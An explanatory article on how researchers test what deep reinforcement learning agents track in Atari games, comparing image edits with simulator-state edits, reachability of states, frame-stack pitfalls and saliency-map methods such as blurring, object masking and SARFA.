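# Image edits and simulator-state edits as tests of deep reinforcement learning agents

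## What the agent sees and what the simulator holds

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network to choose an agent's actions. The agent plays a game or moves about a simulated world, collects rewards, and over millions of steps learns to favour the actions that bring more of them. Nobody specifies what the trained network should respond to, and its weights are very hard to interpret, so researchers experiment on trained agents. They alter either the image the agent receives or the game itself, which then draws its image as usual, and record what the agent does differently. Most of these experiments use games for the Atari 2600, a home console of the 1970s, and most use the Arcade Learning Environment, a software package that emulates the console and passes its screens to an agent.

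In Pong, one of the simplest of these games, two paddles on opposite sides of the screen hit a ball back and forth, and a side scores when the ball gets past the other side's paddle. The agent controls the right paddle and the game's program controls the left. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025), the left paddle moves down if the ball is below it and up if the ball is above it, so it follows the ball. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) had an agent play at random for 100,000 frames, recorded the vertical positions of the ball and the left paddle every ten frames, and found a Pearson correlation of 99.6%.

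Suppose one trained agent moves its paddle according to the height of the ball, and another according to the height of the opposing paddle, which is nearly the same. The two would play and score alike. Relying on the opposing paddle could even be sensible, since the ball flickers on an Atari screen and, as Delfosse and colleagues point out, the paddle may be the more reliable cue. Watching more ordinary games does little to tell the agents apart, because the ball and the opposing paddle are almost always at similar heights. A tester has to separate the two heights deliberately, either in the image the agent sees or in the simulator's state.

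### From the game's variables to the next move

The reward in Pong is a point won or lost, and the total for a match ranges from −21 to +21. A policy is the agent's rule for acting. It assigns a probability to each available action, given the agent's input. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) uses the textbook definition of a policy as a function of the state of the game. But an Atari agent that learns from images never receives that state.

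The simulator state is the set of variables that the game keeps. Nelson (2021), in *Estimates for the Branching Factors of Atari Games*, defines a state more strictly as enough information to determine how the game will continue. The same state and actions must always lead to the same successors, or to the same probabilities if the game involves chance. The Atari needs little memory to store this state. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, gives the console's memory as 128 bytes, while the 210 by 160 pixel colour image is redrawn 60 times a second.

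Much of the literature treats the console's 128 bytes of memory as the full state, but in Pong they leave out one part of it. Nelson noticed that six of the 104 games in the Arcade Learning Environment, including Pong and Breakout, use a controller with a rotating knob, and that the knob's position is stored outside the console's memory. Restoring a saved copy of the 128 bytes would therefore bring back the ball and the opponent, but not necessarily the position of the knob. Newer simulators are easier to work with. *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) rewrites more than 45 Atari games from scratch, and its version of Pong keeps the state in one object with readable entries for the players' positions, the ball's velocity and the scores.

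A renderer turns a simulator state into an image, and some information is lost in the process. Some games keep a counter for when a destroyed enemy will reappear, and nothing on the screen shows its value. As Hausknecht and Stone (2015) observe in *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs*, a single Pong screen shows where the ball and paddles are but not the ball's velocity. Many different states can therefore produce the same image.

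The observation is the input the network receives, which is not quite the same as the picture. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual preparation for Atari games. Software converts each frame to greyscale, often merges consecutive frames so that flickering objects don't vanish, and gives the network the last four processed frames together. These four frames, called the frame stack, let the network detect motion, because a ball's changing position shows its direction and speed. At the common image size of 84 by 84 pixels, an observation contains 28,224 grey values. The agent usually chooses one action for every four frames of the game, so the stack covers about a fifth of a second. That is long enough to track the Pong ball but too short to track a hidden counter that runs for several seconds.

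At each turn of the loop, the simulator holds a state, S, and the renderer draws an image from it. That image and the three before it form the observation, O. The network turns O into one number for each possible action, and the agent uses those numbers to choose an action, A. The simulator then computes the next state and the reward from S and A, and the loop repeats until the game ends. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) shows this chain as a causal graph, with the renderer as the link between the game's variables and the pixels. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2020) expresses much the same loop as a set of equations, with an extra term for agents that have a memory.

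The state S affects the agent's action A only through the image. The simulator computes the next state from S and A without using the image, so if someone edits the image, the game still continues from its actual state.

### Two places to intervene

In causal analysis, do(Y = y) means that an experimenter sets the variable Y to the value y, overriding whatever normally determines it. This differs from selecting the occasions when Y happened to equal y. Suppose a researcher collects every moment from recordings of Pong when the opposing paddle was low. In nearly all of them the ball was low too, so the researcher can't separate the effects of the two. Setting the paddle low directly leaves the ball where it was, so the paddle's effect can be measured separately.

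In the loop above, a researcher can intervene on the observation or the state. An observation edit, do(O = o'), replaces the network's input with an altered version o' and leaves the simulator state unchanged. A state edit, do(S = s'), replaces the game's variables with an altered set s', and the renderer then draws the image as usual.

When the ball and the opposing paddle in Pong are both near the top of the screen, a researcher can use an observation edit to paint the paddle at the bottom of the image. The agent chooses its move from the painted image, but the paddle is still at the top in the game, and the renderer will draw it there at the next step unless the researcher paints the image again. A state edit instead changes the variable that holds the paddle's height, so the paddle is actually at the bottom. The game's program starts to move it back up towards the ball, but the opponent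 may miss if the agent returns the ball quickly enough. A state edit can therefore change the agent's score by making the game easier or harder, even if the agent's behaviour stays the same.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, formally modelled observation edits to study attacks on agents. The agent receives a false version ν(s) of the true state s and acts on it, while the environment continues from s. In their example, a car's satellite navigation gives the wrong location, so the car plans a route from there and drives into a real wall. An older model changes the true state instead, which they think suits physical changes such as a different mass or length. In their model, the false version is itself one of the environment's states, usually close to the true one, whereas an edited image need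 not correspond to any state the game could be in.

The observation is a stack of four images, so an image edit or a state edit can make the images inconsistent with one another. If the researcher paints the paddle low in only the newest image, the network receives a stack in which the paddle jumps down the screen. After a state edit, the renderer draws the new state in the newest image, but the three older images still show the game before the edit. They stay in the stack for up to three more decisions unless the researcher rebuilds it.

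In practice researchers use four families of edit. Three of them change the observation:

- Blurring and masking smear part of a frame, or cover it with grey or with the background colour, to imitate the absence of whatever was there.
- Generative models, which are networks trained to produce images, create a counterfactual frame: one close to the original for which the agent is meant to choose a different action.
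- Image editors add an object to the frame or remove one, and leave the rest of the picture alone.

The remaining family changes the state:

- State edits overwrite the simulator's variables, such as a position, a speed, a timer or the score, and leave the drawing to the renderer.

Researchers were late to adopt state edits, partly because the original Atari games are closed programs. *Toybox* (Tosch, Clary and colleagues, 2019) includes the standard diagram of reinforcement learning with an arrow at every point where a researcher might intervene. Researchers already manipulated the agent's perception, actions and reward. The arrow to the environment is dotted to mark an intervention that, according to the paper, people did not typically consider.

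### What it means to track something

An agent tracks a feature if changing only that feature systematically changes the agent's behaviour. Describing how the agent behaves in ordinary play therefore doesn't establish that it tracks the feature.

Déletang and colleagues built a small example that shows the difference clearly. An agent walks up a T-shaped maze and turns left or right to find a reward pill. The floor is either grass or sand. They trained agent A in mazes where each type of floor always went with the same side for the pill, and agent B in mazes with all four combinations. In mazes like the ones A had trained on, the two agents behaved alike, each going left with probability 0.996 when the pill was on the left. Then the experimenters set the pill's location independently of the floor. B still went to the pill with probability 0.996, but A found it only about half the time, with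 probability 0.536 when it was on the left and 0.473 when it was on the right. When they set the floor instead, A's choice of side followed it almost perfectly, while B's did not follow it at all.

Pong has the same structure, with the ball and the opposing paddle in place of the pill and the floor. An agent tracks the ball if moving the ball up, with the opposing paddle held still, makes the agent's own paddle go up. It tracks the opposing paddle if moving that paddle up, with the ball held still, has the same effect. It may well track both, to different degrees, or track the ball only when the ball is close. Unlike in the maze, moving one while holding the other still produces arrangements that almost never occur in normal play, and the agent's response to these might not predict its response to familiar ones very well.

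Two other claims sound like this one. The weaker is that the network's output is sensitive to certain pixels. A saliency map, a heat map of how much each part of an image affects the output, supports this kind of claim. In a well-known example from *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017), the map for a strong Pong agent lit up around the agent's own paddle and almost nowhere else as the ball approached. The paper's interpretation was that the agent "attends to very little besides its own paddle: not even the ball". But such a map is made by blurring small regions and measuring how much the output changes, which doesn't test how the agent responds when the ball is moved. The output can also change without changing which action ranks highest. Moreover, the pixels of the opposing paddle show where the opponent is and, very nearly, where the ball is. Atrey and colleagues make the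 general point that many concepts can map to the same pixels, so a change in output doesn't by itself reveal which concept is at work. Blüml and colleagues likewise hold that such maps help to find the decisive regions of an image but don't explain the reasoning.

The stronger claim is that the agent pursues an object as a goal. An agent that tracks the opposing paddle is presumably using the paddle's height to predict where the ball will be, not pursuing the paddle itself. The test for intention in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) shows how much more a claim about goals requires. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its action if another action would be just as good for it once that action was also guaranteed to bring about the outcome. In the paper's example, Alice waters her plants so that they will grow, and would stop if they were certain to grow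 anyway. The equivalent test in Pong would be to guarantee that the ball comes back whatever the agent does and see whether the agent still moves, which is a different experiment from moving the ball and recording where the paddle goes.

Even a well-designed test of goals rests on strong assumptions. According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), behaviour can identify an agent's goal, even in principle, only if the agent observes everything, maximises its utility optimally and generalises perfectly to new environments, and the experimenter can design those environments freely. An editable simulator gives the experimenter much of that freedom, but it doesn't make an Atari agent play optimally or generalise perfectly.

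## When an edited frame is one the agent could meet

An editable simulator will accept arrangements of a game that no amount of play would produce, and an image editor can go further and make pictures that the game would never draw. An agent's response means different things in these situations, so it helps to separate five cases:

- States the agent visits. In Pong, a strong agent's paddle is rarely far from where the ball will arrive.
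- Reachable states the agent does not visit. The agent's paddle sits at the top of the screen while the ball goes past near the bottom. A beginner gets into this position all the time.
- States the simulator accepts but play never produces. In Breakout, a paddle bounces a ball at a wall of bricks. Tosch and colleagues launched the ball at every angle in steps of 5 degrees, and a perfectly horizontal ball bounced from side to side forever, touching neither the bricks nor the paddle.
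- Sequences that cannot occur, made up of images that can. The ball is on the left of the screen in one frame and on the right in the next.
- Images that no state renders, such as a Pong screen with a smeared ball, or random pixels.

It can be hard to tell which case an edit belongs to, partly because different states can produce the same image. For example, a state that never occurs in play may differ from an ordinary one only in a hidden counter, so the agent receives an ordinary image.

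An odd-looking image can also be genuine. Tosch and colleagues compared screenshots of Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man. One enemy was missing from the original game's screenshot because the Atari draws only some of its moving objects in each frame. Erasing that enemy by hand might therefore produce an image that the game sometimes draws. However, agents usually receive merged frames, in which such gaps mostly disappear, so an erasure that is ordinary in a raw frame could be impossible in the network's input.

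Proving that no state renders an image is even harder. *Counterfactual States for Atari Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2019) includes a generated frame of the submarine game Seaquest with two submarines, and labels it unrealistic. Probably no state of the game renders that frame, but the Atari's 128 bytes of memory can hold 2^1,024 combinations of values, too many to check one by one.

### On-policy, off-policy and unreachable states

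*Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Witty, Lee and colleagues, 2018) formally defines the cases that concern states. Let S be the set of all states, S₀ the set of starting states, π the trained agent's policy, and α a small positive number.

- On-policy states are those the agent encounters with probability greater than α when it follows π from a starting state.
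- Reachable states are those an agent encounters with probability greater than α when it follows any policy at all.
- Off-policy states are the reachable states that are not on-policy.
- Unreachable states are the states in S that are not reachable.

In a fully deterministic game, the threshold α makes no difference, since a policy either reaches a state or doesn't. It matters more in a game with a lot of chance, because any exact arrangement of a dozen moving objects may be very improbable under every policy. An α set too high would then classify ordinary positions as unreachable.

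Witty and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a gridworld, a board that an agent crosses one square at a time. The agent always starts from the same square and can move right, right and up, or right and down. It earns a reward of +1 at a goal square. Because every move takes it to the right, it can never enter the upper left corner, the lower left corner, or the lower corner just behind a wall. These states are unreachable, but if a researcher placed the agent in the upper left corner, it could still reach the goal.

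The set S contains only states for which the game's rules define what happens next. Random pixels aren't a state, so they don't count as an unreachable one, and Witty and colleagues would not expect any agent to cope with them. Sequences of states could produce only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, since a stack of 28,224 grey values, each with 256 levels, can take 2^225,792 forms, while the console's memory has roughly 2^1,024 states.

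The same three sets give three grades of generalisation. An agent has high repetition performance if, in every on-policy state, its estimate of future reward is within δ of the reward it goes on to earn, and that reward is within β of the best possible. Interpolation applies these conditions to every action in off-policy states, and extrapolation applies them in unreachable states. An agent that stored a separate value for each square of the gridworld could pass the repetition and interpolation tests by visiting every reachable square in training. Most people would not call that generalisation, and only the extrapolation test would reveal it.

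An agent may have seen a state during training that it no longer visits, since agents take many random actions during training and play badly at first. Witty and colleagues wanted unreachable states partly for this reason and partly for experimental control. A researcher can produce off-policy states without editing anything, by making the agent take 10 or 20 random actions or by giving it a game that a person or another agent has half played. But such a state usually differs from the familiar ones in several ways at once, so if the agent fails, it's hard to tell which difference caused the failure. A researcher who edits the simulator's state can change one thing at a time, as Witty and colleagues did in Amidar.

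Two states can have similar features and still be far apart in play, so similarity is a poor guide to reachability. *RACCER* (2023), a method for explaining agents' choices through alternative states, therefore measures how many actions lead from one state to another. Reversing the direction of the Pong ball, for example, leaves a single screen looking the same, but the ball has to reach a paddle before the game will produce that state. Some environments also have whole regions of states that an agent can't reach. *SUN* (2026), a paper on exploration, reports that the standard control task Acrobot has unreachable configurations, while some in the task Pendulum are only hard to reach.

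### Reachability in work on generalisation

In *Explore-Go*, Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2024) dropped the threshold and counted a state as reachable if some sequence of actions, starting from the training tasks, has a non-zero probability of leading to it. Their example of an unreachable task has a new background colour, because the agent cannot change the background.

In one test environment, an agent has to reach the centre of a cross-shaped board. Each of the four training tasks has its own background colour and starting position, and along the best routes the colour alone determines the correct move. An agent trained with a standard algorithm learned all four tasks but did not perform reliably with a new colour. The method Explore-Go makes the agent wander for a random number of steps at the start of each training episode, then trains it from wherever it ends up. The agent therefore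 sees each colour in many positions, with different correct moves, and it did significantly better on new colours. On Procgen, a set of 16 games with randomly generated levels, Explore-Go made no clear difference in 11 games, appeared to help in three and appeared to hurt in two.

In *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2024) tried the method in Four Rooms, a gridworld small enough to list every state. A test layout is reachable only if its doorways and goal both match those of some training layout. The agents trained on 200 layouts and were then tested on 200 unreachable ones, where wandering again improved their performance.

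The agent's own habits created the link between colour and move, so different actions could break it. *Bad Habits* (2023) introduced the term "policy confounding" for this effect. A policy influences what the agent will observe, and so creates correlations that hold only along the agent's usual paths. *Breaking Habits* (2025) lists five studies that report evidence of policy confounding. A tester can detect this kind of habit just by pushing the agent off its usual path.

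In Pong, by contrast, the game's own program produces the correlation between the ball and the opposing paddle, so it holds even when the agent plays at random. More exploration would do little to separate the two, so the tester probably has to edit the image or the simulator state.

### When the two kinds of edit give the same action

Suppose one researcher paints the ball in a new place and another moves it there in the simulator. If both edits give the network exactly the same input, the network has to respond in the same way.

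Let g be the renderer and any fixed image processing that follows it, so that a state s produces the image g(s). The policy gives each action a the probability π(a | h), where h is the observation history it uses. This history is the last four images for an agent with a frame stack, and every image since the episode began for an agent with a memory.

Now take an edited history h' made up of images x₁, …, xₙ, and suppose that some state trajectory s₁, …, sₙ renders it, meaning that g(sᵢ) = xᵢ for every i. Then, for every action a,

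P(A = a | do(O = h')) = P(A = a | do(S₁ = s₁, …, Sₙ = sₙ)).

To prove this, we find the probability of action a under each edit. After the observation edit, the network receives h', so it chooses a with probability π(a | h'). After the state edit, the renderer produces the images g(s₁), …, g(sₙ), which make up h' by assumption. The state affects the action only through these images, so the probability is again π(a | h').

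The proof applies even to states the agent can't reach. The ball in Breakout never moves horizontally in play, but the agent would respond the same way to a carefully painted image of a ball moving horizontally as to one set up in the simulator. The proof doesn't imply that this response is sensible. The agent may behave oddly when the input is unfamiliar, but it is equally likely to do so with either edit.

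Atrey and colleagues relied on much the same point. They moved the bricks in Breakout by editing the simulator state, and said that someone without an editable simulator could have made the same changes in the pixels. They object only to image edits that are inconsistent with how the game generates its pictures, because the function a network has learned may not be well defined for such images. Careful pixel editing can avoid this inconsistency.

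The result also covers edits that aren't visible in the image. If a researcher changes the counter that determines when an enemy will reappear, every image so far stays the same, and so do the probabilities of the agent's next action. The agent can respond only once the enemy reappears early or late.

The condition that the images match exactly is strict in practice. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) shrank each screen from 210 by 160 pixels to 110 by 84 before cropping it. A ball that moves 20 pixels sideways on the original screen moves 10.5 pixels on the small one, so pasting the ball at a whole-pixel position in the small image can't reproduce the renderer's output. The researcher has to edit the full-size screen and then shrink it. If the network also receives its previous actions or rewards, those have to match as well.

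Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, define a valid state as one that some policy reaches with positive probability, and a realistic state as one within a fixed distance of a valid one. They can't measure that distance directly because nobody knows the full set of valid states, so they use an autoencoder, a network trained to compress images and rebuild them, and treat a badly rebuilt image as unrealistic. This is a reasonable check for plausibility, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will act as it would in the nearby valid state. Attackers exploit such differences in action, and Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which altered pixels drove a Pong agent to −21, the lowest possible score.

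### A ball in four frames

Suppose the Pong ball is at x = 40, 43, 46 and 49 in the four frames of the stack, so it is moving right by 3 pixels per decision. Suppose also that the ball never travels anywhere near 20 pixels between two decisions. A researcher who wants to know how the agent would act if the ball were 20 pixels further to the right can edit the images in three ways.

| Edit | Ball's position in the four frames | Movement between frames |
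|---|---|---|
| No edit | 40, 43, 46, 49 | 3, 3, 3 |
| Move the ball in the last frame only | 40, 43, 46, 69 | 3, 3, 23 |
| Move it in the last frame, then repeat that frame four times | 69, 69, 69, 69 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Move the ball in all four frames | 60, 63, 66, 69 | 3, 3, 3 |

All three edits put the ball at 69 in the newest frame, but only the edit to all four frames keeps its speed the same. The other two are fat-hand interventions, a term Atrey and colleagues borrow from causal modelling for edits that are meant to change one thing but also change something else that matters.

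Two imaginary agents both aim for where the ball will be five decisions later. The first estimates the ball's speed from the newest two frames, and the second averages the speed over the whole stack. In ordinary play, both predict 49 + 5 × 3 = 64. Moving the ball in all four frames changes both predictions to 84. Moving it in the last frame only makes the first agent estimate a speed of 23 and predict 184, which is off the edge of a 160-pixel screen, while the second estimates a speed of about 9.7 and predicts 117.

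A real network may not compute anything this simple, but the example shows how two agents that respond identically to every ordinary ball can respond very differently to an impossible one. The researcher meant to test how the agents respond to the ball's position, but mostly learned how each one estimates its speed.

Repeating a frame makes the ball look stationary, and both imaginary agents would predict 69. Some researchers who generate counterfactual frames fill the stack this way. Gymnasium, a widely used software library that connects agents to games, also fills the first stack of each episode with copies of the first image by default. An agent trained with that setting has seen many motionless stacks, though only with everything in its starting position. In *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019), the missing frames at the start of an episode are blank instead,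 so the agents there would have had less practice with repeated images.

These stacks differ in what Sun and colleagues call history alignment. An image is history-aligned if, given the last few observations, the game could move to a matching state with probability above zero. A ball at 69 is aligned with a history of 60, 63 and 66, but not with one of 40, 43 and 46. Even when all four frames are edited, the ball's new path must not run through a wall or a paddle. The direction of the shift matters too. A sideways shift leaves the ball level with the opposing paddle, as it nearly always is in play, while a large vertical shift would separate them, which seldom or never happens in play.

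### The game continues from the real state

The equivalence covers one choice of action. After that, the two kinds of edit usually part ways, because an observation edit leaves the real objects where they were. Zhang and colleagues' equation for the value of a policy under altered observations makes the split visible:

V(s) = Σₐ π(a | ν(s)) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

Here V(s) is the total future reward the agent can expect from the real state s, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The false observation ν(s) appears only in the policy π, while the probability p of the next state and the reward R depend on the real state s. After a state edit, the edited state instead replaces s throughout.

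In the earlier Pong example, the researcher edits all four frames so that the ball appears at 60, 63, 66 and 69. In the simulator the ball is still at 49, and the renderer will draw it next at 52. If the researcher stops editing the frames, the agent's next stack is 63, 66, 69, 52, so the ball jumps back 17 pixels. If the researcher had instead moved the ball in the simulator and given the agent the same four images, the next stack would be 63, 66, 69, 72.

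The researcher could keep painting the ball 20 pixels ahead of the real one, which works until the painted ball reaches something. It gets to the agent's paddle between six and seven decisions before the real ball does, then passes through because the game checks for collisions only with the real ball. From that point, no sequence of game states would produce the frames the agent receives. Painting the agent's own paddle somewhere else causes trouble sooner, because an upward move shifts the paddle from its real position, not the painted one.

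Sun and colleagues define a separate property, trajectory faithfulness, which requires the recent observations, taken together, to stay within a set distance of the true states. A stack of frames can be perfectly aligned with its own history and still show the ball 20 pixels from its true position.

Even familiar observations can ruin an agent's score if they are false. Zhang and colleagues built an environment with three states and always showed the agent one of the two it was not in. The policy that was best under normal conditions earned no reward because it responded to these false observations, while a policy that chose actions at random was unaffected and earned some. After an observation edit, the agent's next action is therefore better evidence of what it tracks than its later score.

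### Old frames after a state edit

A state edit keeps the objects and the rewards consistent, but frames drawn before the edit remain in the stack until new ones replace them, one at a time. If a researcher pauses the game with the ball at 49, moves it to 69 in the simulator, redraws the newest image and resumes play, the older frames in the stack still show the ball where it was before the move.

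| Decision after the edit | Ball's position in the stack | Movement between frames |
|---|---|---|
| First | 40, 43, 46, 69 | 3, 3, 23 |
| Second | 43, 46, 69, 72 | 3, 23, 3 |
| Third | 46, 69, 72, 75 | 23, 3, 3 |
| Fourth | 69, 72, 75, 78 | 3, 3, 3 |

For the first decision after the state edit, the stack is identical to one made by painting the ball in its new position in the last frame only. The agent therefore responds identically to both, and at this point the state edit is no more natural than the crudest image edit. The stack is consistent again by the fourth decision, but by then the agent has acted three times on a ball that seemed to jump across the screen, so its paddle may be in a different place.

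This can easily happen in current software. JAXtari, by Delfosse and colleagues, lets researchers change the state right after any step of the game, for instance to move an object instantly. Their experiments use standard frame stacking unless they state otherwise.

Edits to velocity have the opposite problem. If the researcher reverses the ball's direction at position 49, the newest image doesn't change, so the agent can't respond yet. The next stack shows the ball at 43, 46, 49 and 46, as if it had bounced with nothing there to hit.

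A state edit can also produce an image that no single state would produce, if it is made while an action is being repeated. Gymnasium has a component that repeats the agent's action for several raw frames, four by default, and keeps the brighter value of each pixel from the last two. If an edit moves the ball from position 49 to 69 between those two frames, and the ball is brighter than the background, the merged image contains two balls. Researchers can avoid this by editing only after one action's repeats have finished and before the next action starts.

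Sometimes the game undoes the edit. Tosch and colleagues concluded that the enemies in the original Amidar follow fixed loops, probably stored as a list of positions. If a researcher moved an enemy, it would jump to the next position on the list, so the frame stack would briefly show it where the researcher put it and then back on its old route.

The simplest way to avoid frames from before the edit is to edit the game before an episode begins, as Witty and colleagues did with their unreachable states. To edit mid-game, the researcher can go back three decisions, put the ball at 60 and replay the same actions, so that the renderer draws all four frames, with the ball at 60, 63, 66 and 69. Loading the edited state as the start of a new episode is riskier, because Gymnasium's default setting would fill the stack with four copies of the same frame, making a ball in mid-flight look stationary.

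Agents with recurrent memory are harder to test with edits, because a recurrent network carries a set of numbers from each decision to the next, and those numbers can retain traces of the old frames until the episode ends. Atrey and colleagues warn that their method would not work well for repeated edits on such agents. When Weltevrede and colleagues trained a recurrent agent in the first-person game ViZDoom, they cleared its memory after each period of wandering, as though the episode had started there. A researcher could do the same after a state edit, but this would also erase the agent's memory of everything else it had observed, such as which corridors of a maze it had already searched. The alternative is to construct an edited history from the first frame of the episode onwards and run the network through all of it.

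## Blurring and masking parts of the frame

Researchers can test whether an agent needs part of the picture by blurring or masking that part and measuring how much the network's output changes. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, which includes the heat map of the Pong agent's own paddle, Sam Greydanus and colleagues blurred one small patch of the screen at a time. Later methods differ from theirs mainly in what they put in the patch or how they score the change in output.

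### Blurring one patch at a time

The agents in that paper have two outputs. One gives each action a raw score, called a logit, and a standard formula called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The other is a value, the network's estimate of future reward. To make a saliency map of one frame, Greydanus and colleagues go through five steps:

1. They make a blurred copy of the whole frame, A, in which each pixel's brightness spreads over its neighbours.
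2. They pick a location (i, j) and build a mask, M, which gives every pixel a weight between 0 and 1. The weight peaks at (i, j) and falls off along a bell curve with a variance of 25, so it is 61% of its peak five pixels away and 14% ten pixels away.
3. They blend the original frame, I, with the blurred copy, so that the blur shows only where the weight is high.
4. They run the network on the original frame and on the blended one, and compare the outputs.
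5. They move five pixels along and repeat. On the agents' 80 by 80 images this gives 256 locations. They then enlarge the grid of scores and lay it over the frame in colour.

With ⊙ for multiplication pixel by pixel, the blended frame and the two scores are

Φ(I, i, j) = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A ⊙ M

S_policy = ½ Σₐ (uₐ − u′ₐ)²

S_value = ½ (V − V′)²

where uₐ is the logit of action a and V is the value for the original frame, and u′ₐ and V′ are the same outputs for the blended frame.

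This example uses invented numbers for one location near the Pong ball. A pixel of the ball has brightness 1 and the black pixel beside it has brightness 0. In the blurred copy both are 0.2, and the mask's weight is 0.9 at both. The ball's pixel becomes 1 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.28 and the black pixel becomes 0 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, so the ball is now a faint smudge. If the logits for up, stay and down change from 2.0, 1.0 and 0.0 to 1.4, 1.0 and 0.2, and the value falls from 0.8 to 0.5, then S_policy = ½ (0.6² + 0² + 0.2²) = 0.20 and S_value = ½ × 0.3² = 0.045. The probability of moving up drops from 67% to 51%, but up is still the most likely move.

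Suppose the blur had raised all three logits by 0.6 instead. S_policy would be ½ × 3 × 0.6² = 0.54, nearly three times as high. Yet the softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the blur would not change how the agent plays. Greydanus and colleagues used logits because logits gave sharper maps than probabilities did.

The score measures how much the output depends on clear information from one region. Greydanus and colleagues interpret the blur as adding uncertainty about the ball's position, because it spreads out the ball's pixels. A person might interpret a smudged ball that way, but the agent never saw one in training, so it may respond as if to a dim ball, no ball, or something else.

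A low score is also hard to interpret. The method blurs only the newest frame, and these agents have a recurrent memory that can retain the ball's position and direction from earlier, sharp frames. The Pong agent could therefore track the ball well and still show almost no saliency around it. Greydanus and colleagues also disturbed the memory, by shrinking its values by 1%. The output changed most just before the ball met the paddle, although they warn that the policy might be most sensitive to any disturbance at that moment.

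Gradient maps, also called Jacobian maps, show the derivative of an output with respect to each pixel, or how fast the output would change if that pixel became very slightly brighter. They require no edit to the frame. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that they take less computation than perturbation methods, which need many runs of the network for each frame. But a derivative describes only the effect of tiny changes, which may have no physical meaning, and Greydanus and colleagues found the resulting maps poor.

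Greydanus and colleagues checked their saliency maps against a known answer by adding pixels at the top of the screen that revealed an expert agent's most likely move. They trained some agents with these hints and others with random pixels in the same place, and the maps clearly separated the two groups in all three games they tried. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, point out that this is the only case in which Greydanus and colleagues verified a map, and that it relied on a feature they had inserted themselves. Nobody has a known answer for ordinary play, and Atrey and colleagues instead tested claims drawn from saliency maps by editing the game's state.

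### Covering whole objects

Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, remove whole objects. Their software finds each object by sliding a small picture of it, such as a ghost from Ms. Pac-Man, across the screen until it fits. It then paints over the object in the background colour. The score uses the Q-value, Q(s, a), which is the network's estimate of total future reward if the agent takes action a now:

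w = Q(s, a) − Q(sₒ, a)

Here s is the original frame, sₒ is the frame without the object, and a is the action the agent chose. If the network's value for moving right is 12 with a ghost on the screen and 15 without it, the ghost's score is −3. Iyer and colleagues call objects with negative scores "bad" and those with positive scores "good".

So w measures how much the object's presence raises or lowers the return the agent expects, which can be quite different from the object's effect on the agent's choice. For example, a ghost that lowers the Q-value of every action by 3 scores −3, but the agent would make the same move without it.

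Iyer and colleagues asked 40 people to predict Ms. Pac-Man's next move. Those who saw object maps were right 58.0% of the time and those who saw screenshots 56.5%, which is not a significant difference. The maps did help in some cases. In one, 75% of the screenshot group expected a left turn towards a cherry, while 60% of the map group correctly predicted that the agent would continue down towards the pellets.

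### Scoring the change for one action

In *Explain Your Move*, Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019) wanted to score only what is relevant to the chosen action. In one of their chess positions, the program Stockfish moves a white bishop to trap Black's rook and queen. White's queen plays no part in the trap, but removing it changes the value of every move, so the earlier scores mark it as important. Removing a certain black pawn makes a different bishop move more attractive but does not affect the chosen one, and the earlier policy score also marks the pawn as important.

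Their method, SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), combines two quantities. Let â be the chosen action, and let P(s, â) be its probability when a softmax turns the Q-values into probabilities. Specificity is the drop in that probability after the edit:

Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â)

Relevance, K, is high when the edit leaves the balance among the other actions alone. SARFA computes a softmax over those other actions before and after the edit, and measures the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D, a standard measure of how far two probability distributions differ. Then

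K = 1 / (1 + D)

S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

The last formula is the harmonic mean, which is low if either K or Δp is low.

If the logits in the Pong example were Q-values, Δp would be 0.665 − 0.507 = 0.158. The share of "stay" in the combined probability of the two other actions falls only from 73% to 69%, so D is about 0.004, K is about 0.996 and S is about 0.27. When all three Q-values rise by 0.6, Δp and S are both zero, whereas the blur score was 0.54.

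In one study, 40 chess players solved 72% of puzzles with SARFA's maps, 57% with no map and 41% with maps scored by the formula of Greydanus and colleagues. This is evidence that SARFA's maps are useful to people, but it doesn't establish that the maps are faithful to the program.

Puri and colleagues changed the score but kept the same blur for Atari games. They acknowledge two problems with the edits. Removing information can't show that an empty chess square matters. Similarly, blurring a plain stretch of background in an Atari game changes nothing, even if the agent relies on that area being empty. The edits can also produce invalid states, such as Pong without a paddle or a chess position without a king. They excluded such chess positions by hand.

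### What to put in the gap

The replacement determines what the researcher is testing.

| Replacement | What the frame then contains | Can the game draw it? |
|---|---|---|
| Blur | A smudge where the object was | Only where there was nothing to blur |
| Grey square | A grey block with sharp edges | Hardly ever, unless the background is grey |
| Black | A gap if the background is black, otherwise a black block | Possibly, on a black background |
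| Background | The scene without the object | Yes, if the object could be absent |

Greydanus and colleagues rejected the grey square because it adds colours and edges of its own. Their example is an image classifier whose confidence in the label "elephant" rises when part of the picture is covered in grey. A researcher who put a grey patch over the Pong ball would measure the combined effect of removing the ball and adding a grey block.

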